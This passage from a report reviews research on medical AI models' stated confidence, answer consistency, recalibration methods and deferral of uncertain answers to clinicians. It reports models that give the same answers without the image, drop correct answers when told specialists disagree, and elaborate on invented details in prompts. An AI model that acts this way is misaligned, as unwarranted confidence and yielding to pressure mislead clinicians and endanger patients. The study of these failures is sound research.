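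Current models do worse than specialists on images even when they are allowed to express doubt. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may say "I don't know". On 200 cases, the best of 16 models scored 758 out of 2,000, while a panel of radiologists scored 988.7. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro were among the leading models. The score combines accuracy with confidence, so a low score could come from too many errors, too much confidence in them, or both.

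### Consistent answers that do not depend on the image

A model that answers "yes" to every question about a chest X-ray is perfectly consistent, and it is also fairly accurate if most of the right answers are "yes". In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) looked for this behavior by asking each question in its original wording and in five rewordings, then once more without the image. They tested five versions of two medical models, MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad, and sorted the results into four groups.

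| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer under all wordings | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Answer varies with the wording | Fragile | Worst |

On PadChest, a Spanish set of X-rays, rewording changed LLaVA-Rad's answer on only 1.5 per cent of questions, so a heatmap would have shown almost no variation across wordings. But 98.5 per cent of its answers were "dangerous", because they stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed.

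Training MedGemma to be consistent made more of its answers "dangerous". On 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, an American dataset, the original model changed its answer under some rewording 42.9 per cent of the time, and 25.5 per cent of its answers were "dangerous". After the most extensive training, it changed its answer only 4.1 per cent of the time, but 78.6 per cent of its answers were "dangerous".

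"Dangerous" is too strong a word for many of these answers. Suppose a model reads every X-ray perfectly but says "yes" when it has no image. On PadChest, where 81 per cent of the right answers are "yes", removing the image would leave 81 per cent of its answers unchanged, and all of these would count as dangerous. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, where about half the right answers are "yes", the figure would be about 50 per cent. LLaVA-Rad's 98.5 per cent and MedGemma's 78.6 per cent are well above the corresponding levels, so the problem is real, but the raw figures overstate it.

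Many of the "dangerous" answers were correct, including 99.6 per cent of those that one version of MedGemma gave on PadChest. The risk is to patients whose X-rays differ from the usual pattern, because the model may give them the usual answer.

Confidence did not help identify these answers, which did not depend on the image, either. Sadanandan and Behzadan calculated confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", not from a figure the models stated, and it was higher for the "dangerous" answers than for the "fragile" ones. A hospital that sent doctors only the low-confidence answers would therefore have them review more of the "fragile" answers and miss more of the "dangerous" ones.

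*PSF-Med* (2026) also found that consistency can come from patterns in the language of the questions. In its tests, rewordings that involved negation changed the answer 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for replacing a word with a similar one. A heatmap built only from synonyms would therefore make a model look much steadier than a heatmap that included negation.

Another test is to swap in a different patient's X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this for 2,548 yes-or-no questions, choosing X-rays that reversed the right answer. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Four others used the image, but after the swap they still kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. Confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the relevant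 part of the image.

Some users test an answer by asking "are you sure?". Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Conviction Without Evidence* with 60 image questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, using either the real image or a blank one. On 38 of the questions, a leading model had given the same correct answer in ten out of ten runs with each image, so the real-image and blank-image rows of a heatmap would have been identical.

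When asked once, in Italian, "Are you sure of this answer? Reconsider carefully", the model changed 62.5 per cent of its answers with the real image and 51.8 per cent with the blank one. When the researchers instead claimed that three specialists disagreed, it changed 94.4 and 98.1 per cent respectively. A changed answer was therefore no sign that the model lacked an image. On the 38 questions, 99 of the 100 answers that had changed after ten challenges went from right to wrong, but the researchers had chosen questions the model got right, so there was little room for improvement.

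The model's written comments were a little more useful. It mentioned the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions, but still gave a confident answer to 29 of those. The comments would have warned a reader who noticed them, but software that recorded only the chosen option would have lost them.

### False details in the prompt

A model can also repeat an error that was already in the prompt. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a condition. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. This happened in 50 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

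Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so random word choice was not the main cause. Rerunning these prompts would probably repeat many of the errors. Rewording the prompts would be unlikely to help either, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the invented detail. The error would show up only if one version left the detail out, and with a real patient's notes nobody would know which detail to remove.

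A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate across six models from 66 to 44 per cent, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of them, from 53 to 23 per cent. All six models are now old. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a warning that one misleading phrase can prompt a "confident yet entirely wrong answer". The study measured whether models elaborated on the misleading detail, not how sure they said they were, so it doesn't show whether their stated confidence would have been lower in these cases.

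The style of the text containing a false claim may also matter. HIT Consultant (2026) describes a follow-up by the same group, in which models tended to accept false claims in a realistic hospital discharge summary. If one model writes a false statement into a patient's record, a second model that summarises the record may repeat it. Their agreement would look like confirmation, although both statements come from one error.

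Invented details make errors easy for researchers to grade. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) used 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which were about things that do not exist. Any substantive answer to one of those 45 is unsupported by design. Asking a model for its confidence on such questions would be a simple test of whether its stated confidence falls when it should.

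### Reading stated confidence and agreement together

Answers with high stated confidence and high agreement look the most reliable, but the errors described above have both. The checks can also lead a reader to distrust a correct answer. In the psychiatry study, GPT-4 stated a confidence below 20 on 65 per cent of the questions it got right, yet it gave the same answer all ten times on 90 per cent of them. Many of its correct answers must therefore have combined very low stated confidence with perfect agreement.

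Using the table requires a cut-off for each signal. With a saturated model, nearly every answer will fall in the two rows with high stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Agreement | What it suggests | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The answer is more likely to be right than most | A consistent error, a list without the right answer, an answer that ignores the image, or a false detail copied from the prompt |
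| High | Low | The stated figure is too high for at least some of the replies | A correct answer among the replies, or several acceptable treatments that only look like a disagreement |
| Low | High | The two signals conflict, so neither settles the matter | A correct answer from a model that states low figures by habit, or a common diagnosis repeated without enough evidence |
| Low | Low | The model probably can't answer reliably | A correct answer that only a few wordings produce, or a set of replies that are all wrong, so that choosing the most common one would not help |

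## Can a model's stated confidence be corrected?

A few hundred graded answers are usually enough to make a model's stated confidence roughly match its accuracy, at least on questions of the same kind. Making that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones is harder and takes extra information about each answer or further training of the model.

### Formulas that adjust the figure

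Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its confidence figures afterwards, using answers already known to be right or wrong. The two most common formulas work with the logit of the confidence c, which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(c) = ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

A confidence of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39, while a confidence of 0.50 has a logit of 0. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns a logit back into a probability. The formulas are:

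- Temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(c) ÷ T)
- Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

The analyst chooses T, or a and b, to fit the graded answers. This T is separate from the temperature setting used when a model generates text. A stated confidence of 100 per cent has an infinite logit, so software usually changes it to about 99 per cent first.

The table applies both formulas to the invented model used earlier to explain calibration plots, with T = 2.1, a = 0.39 and b = 0.23. For a stated confidence of 0.80, for example, Platt scaling gives σ(0.39 × 1.39 + 0.23) = 0.68.

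| Stated confidence | Accuracy | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ECE: 0.12 | | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| AUROC: 0.60 | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On a calibration plot, the point for the most confident answers moves left from 0.95 to 0.80, onto the diagonal. But the 12 wrong answers in that group still have the same confidence as the 48 right ones, and it is still the highest of any group. The order of the answers hasn't changed, so the AUROC hasn't either. The near-perfect ECE is also too optimistic, because the formulas were tested here on the same 100 answers used to fit them.

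Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that any formula that keeps confidence figures in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Platt scaling does this whenever a is positive. Shen also tested the formulas on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, fitting them to 200 questions from each of two tasks and scoring them on the rest.

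Temperature scaling often failed because it can pull a figure towards 50 per cent but not past it. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5 per cent of school science questions right, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE much below 0.25, and lowered it from 0.687 to 0.262. Platt scaling can also shift every figure downwards, and it lowered the ECE to 0.030. However, the model's AUROC was 0.516, so the corrected figures were probably all close to 25 per cent and little help in spotting errors.

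Isotonic regression, described earlier as a way to draw a calibration plot, can also correct stated confidence by replacing each figure with the accuracy of its group. When it merges two groups, their answers become tied. In the earlier example, answers at 0.80 and 0.60 all become 0.575, which loses the model's ranking of one group above the other. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression did about as well as Platt scaling on ECE, but it reduced the number of different figures from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. Ties can change the AUROC slightly and leave fewer places to put a cut-off.

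These formulas compare well with steering a model's internal confidence signal. Zhao and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to half of the stated confidence figures from two small models and tested it on the other half. In all four comparisons, it gave a lower ECE than their best adjustment of the internal signal.

But a formula fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best value of T was 0.97 on school science and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions. The first value leaves a stated 95 per cent at 95, while the second lowers it to 58. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found a similar problem with token probabilities on mathematics questions, where a correction might carry over from one dataset to another but not the other way round.

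### Recalibration on medical images

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three sets of questions about medical images. All eight were overconfident, and the larger ones were not consistently better calibrated.

Better prompts made little difference. The researchers tried telling the models to reason first, warning them about confident mistakes, and asking for several guesses with a probability for each. On open-ended questions, the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an average ECE of 0.419 for stated confidence. The best prompt, which asked for several guesses, lowered it to 0.356, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.042. On questions with a fixed choice of answers, such as yes or no, Platt scaling lowered it from 0.243 to 0.038.

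The researchers scored the corrections on questions that weren't used to fit them but came from the same three sets. With equal-count bins, the remaining error was about 0.10 for both kinds of question. Tied figures and small bins may explain part of that, but the real error could well be larger than 0.04.

A more elaborate prompting method also fell short of Platt scaling. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues threatened a model with punishment for confident errors, challenged its answer, and had a second model revise the stated confidence. This lowered the average ECE of LLaVA-Med, a medical model, from 0.443 to 0.262 on fixed-choice questions. Unlike Platt scaling, the method needed no graded answers and raised the AUROC, from 0.495 to 0.551.

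To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a second signal, a score for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination. They call the method hallucination-aware calibration. It works like this:

1. Get the model's answer and its stated confidence c.
2. Generate ten more replies with the original image and ten with a slightly altered copy.
3. Group the replies by meaning and compare how they are spread for the two images. This gives a hallucination score h, which is higher when the answer seems to depend less on the image.
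4. Calculate the new confidence as σ(a × c + b × h + d), with a, b and d fitted to graded answers.

The fitted b was never positive, so a higher hallucination score never raised the confidence. Two answers with a stated confidence of 90 per cent can now get different figures, so the ranking can change.

Across the eight models, the AUROC rose by an average of 0.053 over both stated confidence and agreement, and by 0.101 for stated confidence on open-ended questions. The results were inconsistent on fixed-choice questions, where a different second signal, the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", worked better. The calibration error was about the same as with Platt scaling alone.

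Much of the gain may come from sampling more replies. On open-ended questions, the added signal raised the AUROC of InternVL3-8B's stated confidence from 0.614 to about 0.74, but semantic entropy alone reached 0.751. Semantic entropy was also slightly better for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The combination clearly beat semantic entropy only for Qwen3-VL-8B, at 0.77 against 0.67. A hospital that can sample 20 extra replies per question should therefore check whether it needs the stated confidence.

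Most of the method's benefit appeared with only 10 to 25 graded answers, and the results stabilized after 100 to 200. Fitting the method on one of the three image sets and testing it on the others made fairly little difference. That is more encouraging than Shen's result, but the three sets contain similar questions about similar images, while Shen's tasks, school science and common misconceptions, are quite different from each other.

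### Fine-tuning on medical images

A model can also learn to write better confidence figures itself. The training method in *Just how sure are you?* uses four versions of each image question. The image is either the real one or a black one, and the answer options are either the original ones or the right answer mixed with wrong options from other questions. The model answers each version ten times, which gives an estimate of its success rate.

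Training then pushes the stated confidence towards that success rate, and the change in confidence between versions towards the change in success rate. If a model is right nine times out of ten with the image and four times out of ten without it, its confidence should fall by 50 points when the image is removed. A third term pulls all the confidence figures towards 50 per cent to keep them from collapsing to the extremes, and a fourth keeps the model's answers close to what they were before training.

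The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B, which the researchers trained on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniMedVQA (same source as training) | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA (new) | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA (new, harder) | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
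| Average | 0.416 | 0.155 | 0.549 | 0.693 |

On questions like those in training, discrimination became very good (AUROC 0.926) while calibration got slightly worse. The pull towards 50 per cent may have worsened calibration by making the stated confidence too low for many right answers. Platt scaling could probably correct that, but it could not have produced the high AUROC.

Much less of the gain in discrimination carried over to new questions. On MedXpertQA the model answered 23.4 per cent of questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.184, so its average confidence was at most 41.8 per cent. Training had therefore greatly lowered the model's stated confidence, but that confidence was still no better than chance at identifying errors. The average ECE does not show this difference. All the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers did not compare their method with Platt scaling, which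 can lower the ECE with far less computation when graded answers are available.

### Four specialists and a consistency check

Some methods try to correct confidence without any graded answers. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, gave the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, four different prompts, so that it answered as a specialist in lungs, the heart, the nervous system or the digestive system. Each "specialist" chose an answer, explained it and stated a confidence. The system then did the following:

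1. It wrote four questions about the factual claims in each explanation.
2. It answered them once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
3. It multiplied the stated confidence by the share of answer pairs that matched. With a stated confidence of 0.90 and three matches out of four, the score is 0.675.
4. It added up the scores for each option and chose the highest. The final confidence depended on the scores of the specialists who had chosen that option and on how many there were.

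On 250 questions from MedQA, the set of US medical licensing questions, the full system had an ECE of 0.091, an AUROC of 0.630 and an accuracy of 59.2 per cent. The lung specialist alone, without the check, had 0.355, 0.574 and 54.4 per cent. The improvement in ECE is well outside the margin of error, but the 95 per cent intervals for AUROC (0.561–0.699 and 0.533–0.616) overlap, as do those for accuracy. The system mainly lowered the stated confidence, from an average of 90 per cent to 57 per cent, which happens to be close to its accuracy.

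Martinez chose the questions largely because the four specialists disagreed about them, and added some on which they agreed. The model was far less accurate on this set than it might be on ordinary exam questions, so almost any method that cut its confidence by a third would have improved the ECE. On easier questions, the same cut could make it underconfident. A hospital also couldn't know whether a question belonged to the harder group without first running all four specialists.

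On 250 questions from MedMCQA, which rely more on memorised facts, the ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.176, but adding the check to the four specialists lowered accuracy from 46.8 to 44.0 per cent. A wrong explanation can pass the check if the model relies on the same false fact both times. The full system also needs about 16 times as many calls to the model. Martinez did not test Platt scaling, arguing that it needs graded answers, so it is unclear whether the extra computing achieves more than this simple formula would.

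### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. One way to train confidence is to base the score on the Brier score:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. As with the Brier score, stating the true probability gives the best result on average. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 if it states 0.60 and only 0.24 if it states 0.95. The reward should therefore correct saturation.

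Training corrects a model's stated confidence only partly, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows. Before training, each of three models stated a confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than 5 per cent of its replies. The paper proves that training pushes a model towards or away from a figure in proportion to how often the model already writes it. If a model writes 0.95 in 98 per cent of its replies and 0.60 in the rest, the push towards 0.60 is about a thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model wrote each figure half the time. In practice, training uses a small batch of replies to each question, and a batch in which every reply states 0.95 contains no evidence that 0.60 would score better.

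After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B was 39.1 per cent less accurate on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the outcome of that reply (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the right ones get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30, so the average target over all 50 is still 0.60. The researchers pick equal numbers of replies for each target, so low targets appear in training as often as high ones. The model learns to state confidence from all of the selected replies but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

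| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Brier reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

All the training used mathematics, so the last two columns show how well the gains hold on new subjects. The combination did best there too, but its ECE was twice as high as on mathematics. CalibSFT alone made discrimination worse on new subjects. Adding CalibSFT to four other reward methods also improved their results without lowering average accuracy. None of the 16 test sets was medical.

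Reward-based training has also been used on medical models, but the choice of reward matters. In *CARE*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical images and got a lower ECE than six other medical models on three benchmarks (0.115 to 0.290). They measured confidence as an average token probability, not as a figure the model stated. Their reward adds the confidence for a right answer and subtracts half of it for a wrong one, so the model earns the most by being as confident as possible whenever its chance of being right is above one third. Confidence rose during training, so the better calibration may be due in large part to the model's higher accuracy.

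*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the confidence that a model states for each report on an X-ray or scan, or for each sentence in it. In this work, correctness is a matter of degree, measured for example by similarity to a reference report, so "80 per cent" means an expected quality score of 0.8 rather than an 80 per cent chance that the report is right.

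### Teaching a model its own success rate

Asking a question ten times takes more computation than asking it once, so it would help if a model could learn to state the result of those ten attempts in a single reply. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 4B, following a plan fixed in advance. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and Cacioli trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. These training targets resemble agreement scores, but they required an answer key. Training on ordinary agreement scores would have taught the model to state high confidence in its consistent errors.

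The planned version failed. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of the remaining 1,107 examples had a target confidence of 95 per cent, so the model learned to write 95. On 1,000 new trivia questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent.

In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli used all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the targets. But the model trained on the real targets now gave almost no figures except 5 and 95 per cent. It was right on 22.3 per cent of the answers it marked 5 and 77.1 per cent of those it marked 95, so both figures were off by about 17 or 18 points. Platt scaling could easily correct them, so this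 is a good case for combining the two approaches. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, which is a large loss in exchange for better confidence.

On MMLU, the general exam, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy there rose from 54.2 to 77.4 per cent, which is hard to attribute to confidence training and may reflect a change in how the model formatted its answers. The evidence for the improvement comes from one model and one training run, and Cacioli presents it as exploratory.

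### Rewriting the answer

A corrected confidence figure is of little use to a reader who sees only "The best treatment is tetracycline". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewords the answer to match the corrected confidence. The system first estimates how confident the answer would sound to a reader and corrects that estimate with Platt scaling. It then looks up hedging phrases that sound about as confident as the corrected figure, and another model rewrites the answer with them. If the corrected figure is 55 per cent, the answer might become "Tetracycline may be an option, but I am not certain".

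The system can also start from token probabilities or from agreement between repeated answers. Yeh and colleagues tested it with five open models on three sets of non-medical questions, fitting the correction on 30 per cent of each set. It cut the calibration error of the wording on the remaining 70 per cent by 38 to 59 per cent, depending on the questions and the starting signal. It also did better than telling the model to hedge.

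A correction fitted on one set and used on another reduced the error by 12 to 47 per cent when it started from the wording and by 30 to 62 per cent when it started from agreement. Agreement was therefore the safer signal for new questions. But it would not help with a mistake the model makes consistently, and might even make that mistake sound more certain.

Three small language models acted as the "readers" in these tests and rated how confident each answer sounded. Yeh and colleagues checked the ratings against human judgements on a separate set of sentences, but nobody has shown that doctors would interpret the rewritten answers the same way. Even a doctor who reads "may be an option" as intended still has to find out that amoxicillin is the safer drug.

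## Can these signals decide which answers a clinician should review?

Stated confidence and agreement between replies can both help choose which answers a clinician should review, but a hospital can't assume either will work. In tests on medical images, a signal that sorted one model's answers well was often useless for another, and changing the prompt or the patients could reverse the result.

### How deferral works

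Deferral means passing low-confidence answers to a person and accepting the rest. Researchers can test it on answers that someone has already graded:

1. Rank the answers by the signal, for example stated confidence.
2. Send the lowest-ranked share to a person. This share is the review budget.
3. Work out the accuracy of the remaining answers.
4. Repeat with other budgets.

A graph of the accuracy of the unreviewed answers against the review budget shows how much that accuracy changes with each extra hour of review. With a useful signal, the line starts at the model's overall accuracy and rises as the budget grows. With random selection, the line stays flat on average, because right and wrong answers are removed in proportion to their numbers.

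The invented model used earlier to explain calibration plots got 74 of 100 answers right and used only three confidence figures: 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. It gives these results:

| Answers sent to a doctor | Number sent | Errors caught | Right answers withheld | Accuracy of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 74 | 74% |
| Confidence below 0.80 | 15 | 6 of 26 | 9 of 74 | 76% |
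| Confidence below 0.95 | 40 | 14 of 26 | 26 of 74 | 80% |

With the higher cut-off, the doctor reads 40 answers and finds 14 errors. Forty answers picked at random would contain about 10 errors, so selecting by confidence finds about four more. The other 12 errors all have a confidence of 0.95, and any cut-off that included them would send every answer to the doctor.

A higher cut-off catches more errors but also withholds more correct answers, and Boie and colleagues conclude that no single cut-off is best for every use. Ties limit the choice further because a cut-off can't separate answers with the same score. A doctor with time to review 20 answers would have to read the 15 scored 0.60 and pick five at random from the 25 scored 0.80.

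The average height of the line over all budgets sums up the signal in one number. For the invented model, this average is 0.788, compared with 0.740 for random review, a gain of 0.048. A perfect ranking, with every error below every right answer, would reach 0.963.

### Tissue images

*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* used this average to compare the 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma 3, the general model from which Google developed MedGemma. The models sorted small images of bowel tissue, called patches, into nine types such as tumour, mucus and smooth muscle, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 for each patch. There were two sets of patches, the first with 10,004 and the second with 7,180 from different patients.

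| Model and set | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Gain over random review | Accuracy after deferring 15% (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma, first set | 40.6 | 0.499 | −0.004 | 40.7 |
| MedGemma, second set | 35.2 | 0.528 | +0.037 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 3, first set | 35.5 | 0.698 | +0.114 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 3, second set | 30.9 | 0.709 | +0.115 | 35.6 |

A perfect ranking would have gained about 0.36 in each row, and Gemma 3 gained nearly a third of that. MedGemma's confidence was nearly the same for every answer, so it provided almost no basis for ranking them.

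A rule that ignored MedGemma's confidence did much better. It ranked the model's answers by how often each tissue label had been right on the first set, and gained 0.148 on that set and 0.225 on the second. The first figure is too optimistic because the rule came from the same patches. Only 23 per cent of the patches that MedGemma labelled "smooth muscle" in the first set were smooth muscle, so a pathologist would do better to check the patches with that label than to go by the confidence figure.

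The researchers also gave MedGemma 1,800 patches from each set, using five different prompts for each patch, and weighted the results to represent the full sets. Using agreement between the five answers to choose which patches to review gained 0.123 over random review on the first set and 0.106 on the second. In the first set, all five answers agreed on about 11 per cent of patches and were right on 78 per cent of those. When no more than two agreed, the most common answer was right only 18 per cent of the time.

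Averaging over all budgets makes agreement look more useful than it is at small budgets, because most of its gain comes at large ones. Using agreement to defer 20 per cent of patches raised accuracy on the rest from 40.0 to 44.2 per cent in the first set, but by less than one point in the second. Gemma 3's stated confidence needed only one query per patch and raised accuracy by 3.1 to 9.5 points at budgets of 10 to 30 per cent.

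Most of the gain from agreement also depended on one of the five prompts, which had a different structure and gave step-by-step rules for telling similar tissues apart. Without that prompt, the gain fell to 0.033 on the first set and disappeared on the second. Using five prompts that differed only in wording produced gains of 0.100 and 0.054 on the two sets, so rewording alone helped somewhat.

The restructured prompt made MedGemma's stated confidence useful too. Its AUROC rose to 0.612 and 0.645, and its gains of 0.112 and 0.141 were similar to Gemma 3's. But accuracy with this prompt was only about 27 per cent, the lowest of the five. The researchers had chosen their main prompt for accuracy across the tissue types, without considering confidence. Adding an instruction to lower confidence when the image was ambiguous lowered average confidence only from 95.2 to 95.1. Anyone choosing a prompt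 for deferral therefore needs to measure accuracy and confidence together.

Neither model is accurate enough for this task, whichever signal is used. A small conventional image classifier trained on labelled patches got 91.1 per cent of the second set right, and 96.3 per cent after deferring 15 per cent.

Ties can also distort the comparison. About 92 per cent of pairs of MedGemma's patches had equal confidence. On one subset, the average accuracy ranged from 0.328 to 0.386 depending on the random order of the tied patches, a difference larger than MedGemma's gain on the second set. The researchers therefore averaged over all possible orders.

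The patches are not independent either. They came from 86 slides in the first set and only 25 in the second, and patches from one slide share its staining and scanning. The published data don't show which patch belongs to which slide, so the researchers estimated the effect by dividing the number of patches by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of patches per slide and ρ is the correlation between patches from the same slide. With 287 patches per slide and a correlation of 0.09, the 7,180 patches carry about as much information as 270 independent ones, and MedGemma's gain of 0.037 would no longer be clearly above zero. Gemma 3's gains would still be clearly above zero at a much higher correlation, but agreement's lead over MedGemma's stated confidence on the second set might not be.

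### Brain scans and the mix of patients

A hospital may care more about the error rate among accepted answers than about the review budget. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open models whether single brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. They used 1,206 slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers. They tried every confidence cut-off to see how many of each model's answers they could accept without exceeding a given error rate.

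For the patients' slices, no cut-off kept errors to 5 per cent for any model, even when it was chosen using the results on those same slices. With a 10 per cent error limit, a cut-off could keep 24.4 per cent of slices for Gemma 4 12B and at most 2.5 per cent for the other models. With a 20 per cent limit, it could keep 57.8 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, 48.3 per cent for Gemma 4 12B and at most 3.4 per cent for the others. Cut-offs chosen this way would probably do worse on new patients.

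Gemma 4's confidence depended mainly on which answer it gave. It averaged 97 per cent for "yes" answers and about 90 per cent for "no" answers, whether or not they were right. A confidence cut-off therefore mostly separated "yes" from "no". Accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence would have kept 51.9 per cent of slices while staying within the 20 per cent target, slightly more than the best cut-off kept.

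That rule would fail in a clinic with fewer tumours. About 70 per cent of the patients' slices showed a tumour or a change caused by treatment, and 17 per cent of Gemma 4's "yes" answers were wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculate that if only 10 per cent of slices were positive, 81 per cent of its "yes" answers would be wrong, even though it would recognise tumours just as well.

Testing on healthy people alone could lead a hospital to choose the worst model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 84 per cent of the volunteers' slices, so it would meet a 20 per cent error target on those slices without any review. But it found only 4 per cent of the abnormalities on the patients' slices.

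Stated confidence also barely reflected how much harder small lesions were to find. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest lesions at nearly twice the rate of the smallest, but its average confidence was 95 per cent for the smallest and 96 per cent for the largest.

The answer key for these scans is imperfect because it came from outlines that experts had drawn using several types of scan, and some lesions may not be visible on the one slice the model saw. The researchers repeated the test for four models using only large lesions and negative slices well away from any outlined area, and still no cut-off met the 5 per cent target.

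### Setting a cut-off from local data

A cut-off that meets its target on past answers may fail on new ones. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, compared nine confidence signals in five open models answering questions about radiology images, pathology images and a mixture of medical images. For each signal, they looked for the lowest "certified" cut-off, meaning one that would, with 95 per cent confidence, keep errors to at most 20 per cent of accepted answers on similar questions.

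With one cut-off for all five models, the best signals, which came from token probabilities, allowed 11.5 per cent of radiology answers and no pathology answers to go without review. When the models rated their own answers from 0 to 100, no cut-off could be certified on any of the three sets.

A shared cut-off has to be strict enough for the weakest model. When each model had its own cut-off, the three most accurate models could each answer between 47.8 and 54.6 per cent of the radiology questions without review. The signal in those cases was either the probability of the token "true" or the output of a detector trained on the model's activations. The share of pathology questions that could be answered without review remained zero, and no signal met a 5 per cent target on any set.

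According to the tissue study, an earlier version of this work found that the models could "safely defer" a quarter of radiology cases and almost no pathology cases. "Defer" there seems to mean leaving the case to the model, which is the opposite of its meaning in this report.

Simpler ways of choosing a cut-off were unreliable. The researchers also tried the lowest cut-off that kept errors to 20 per cent on the graded sample, with no allowance for chance. On new questions, the error rate exceeded that target in 14 of 36 tests, compared with 1 of 20 for certified cut-offs. With a fixed cut-off of 0.8, which needs no graded answers, the error rate exceeded the target in 12 of the 28 tests where any answers were accepted.

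The best use of graded answers depends on how many a hospital has. With 500 radiology questions, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer 48.7 per cent without review if all 500 were used to set the cut-off for an existing detector. Using half of them to train a new detector reduced this to 5.1 per cent, because too few were left to certify the cut-off. With 1,000 questions, training a new detector gave better results for most models, and the share that all five models could answer under one cut-off rose from 6.8 to 37.6 per cent.

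Each radiology image had about 12 questions, so these guarantees apply to new questions about the same images. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted images instead of questions, the share fell to zero for the existing detector and to 30.6 per cent for the new one. The results counted by image are more relevant to a hospital, where most questions will be about new patients.

### How readers respond to doubt

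Without an automatic cut-off, readers have to decide which answers to check, and most see only the model's text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to read a model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. The questions covered general subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old.

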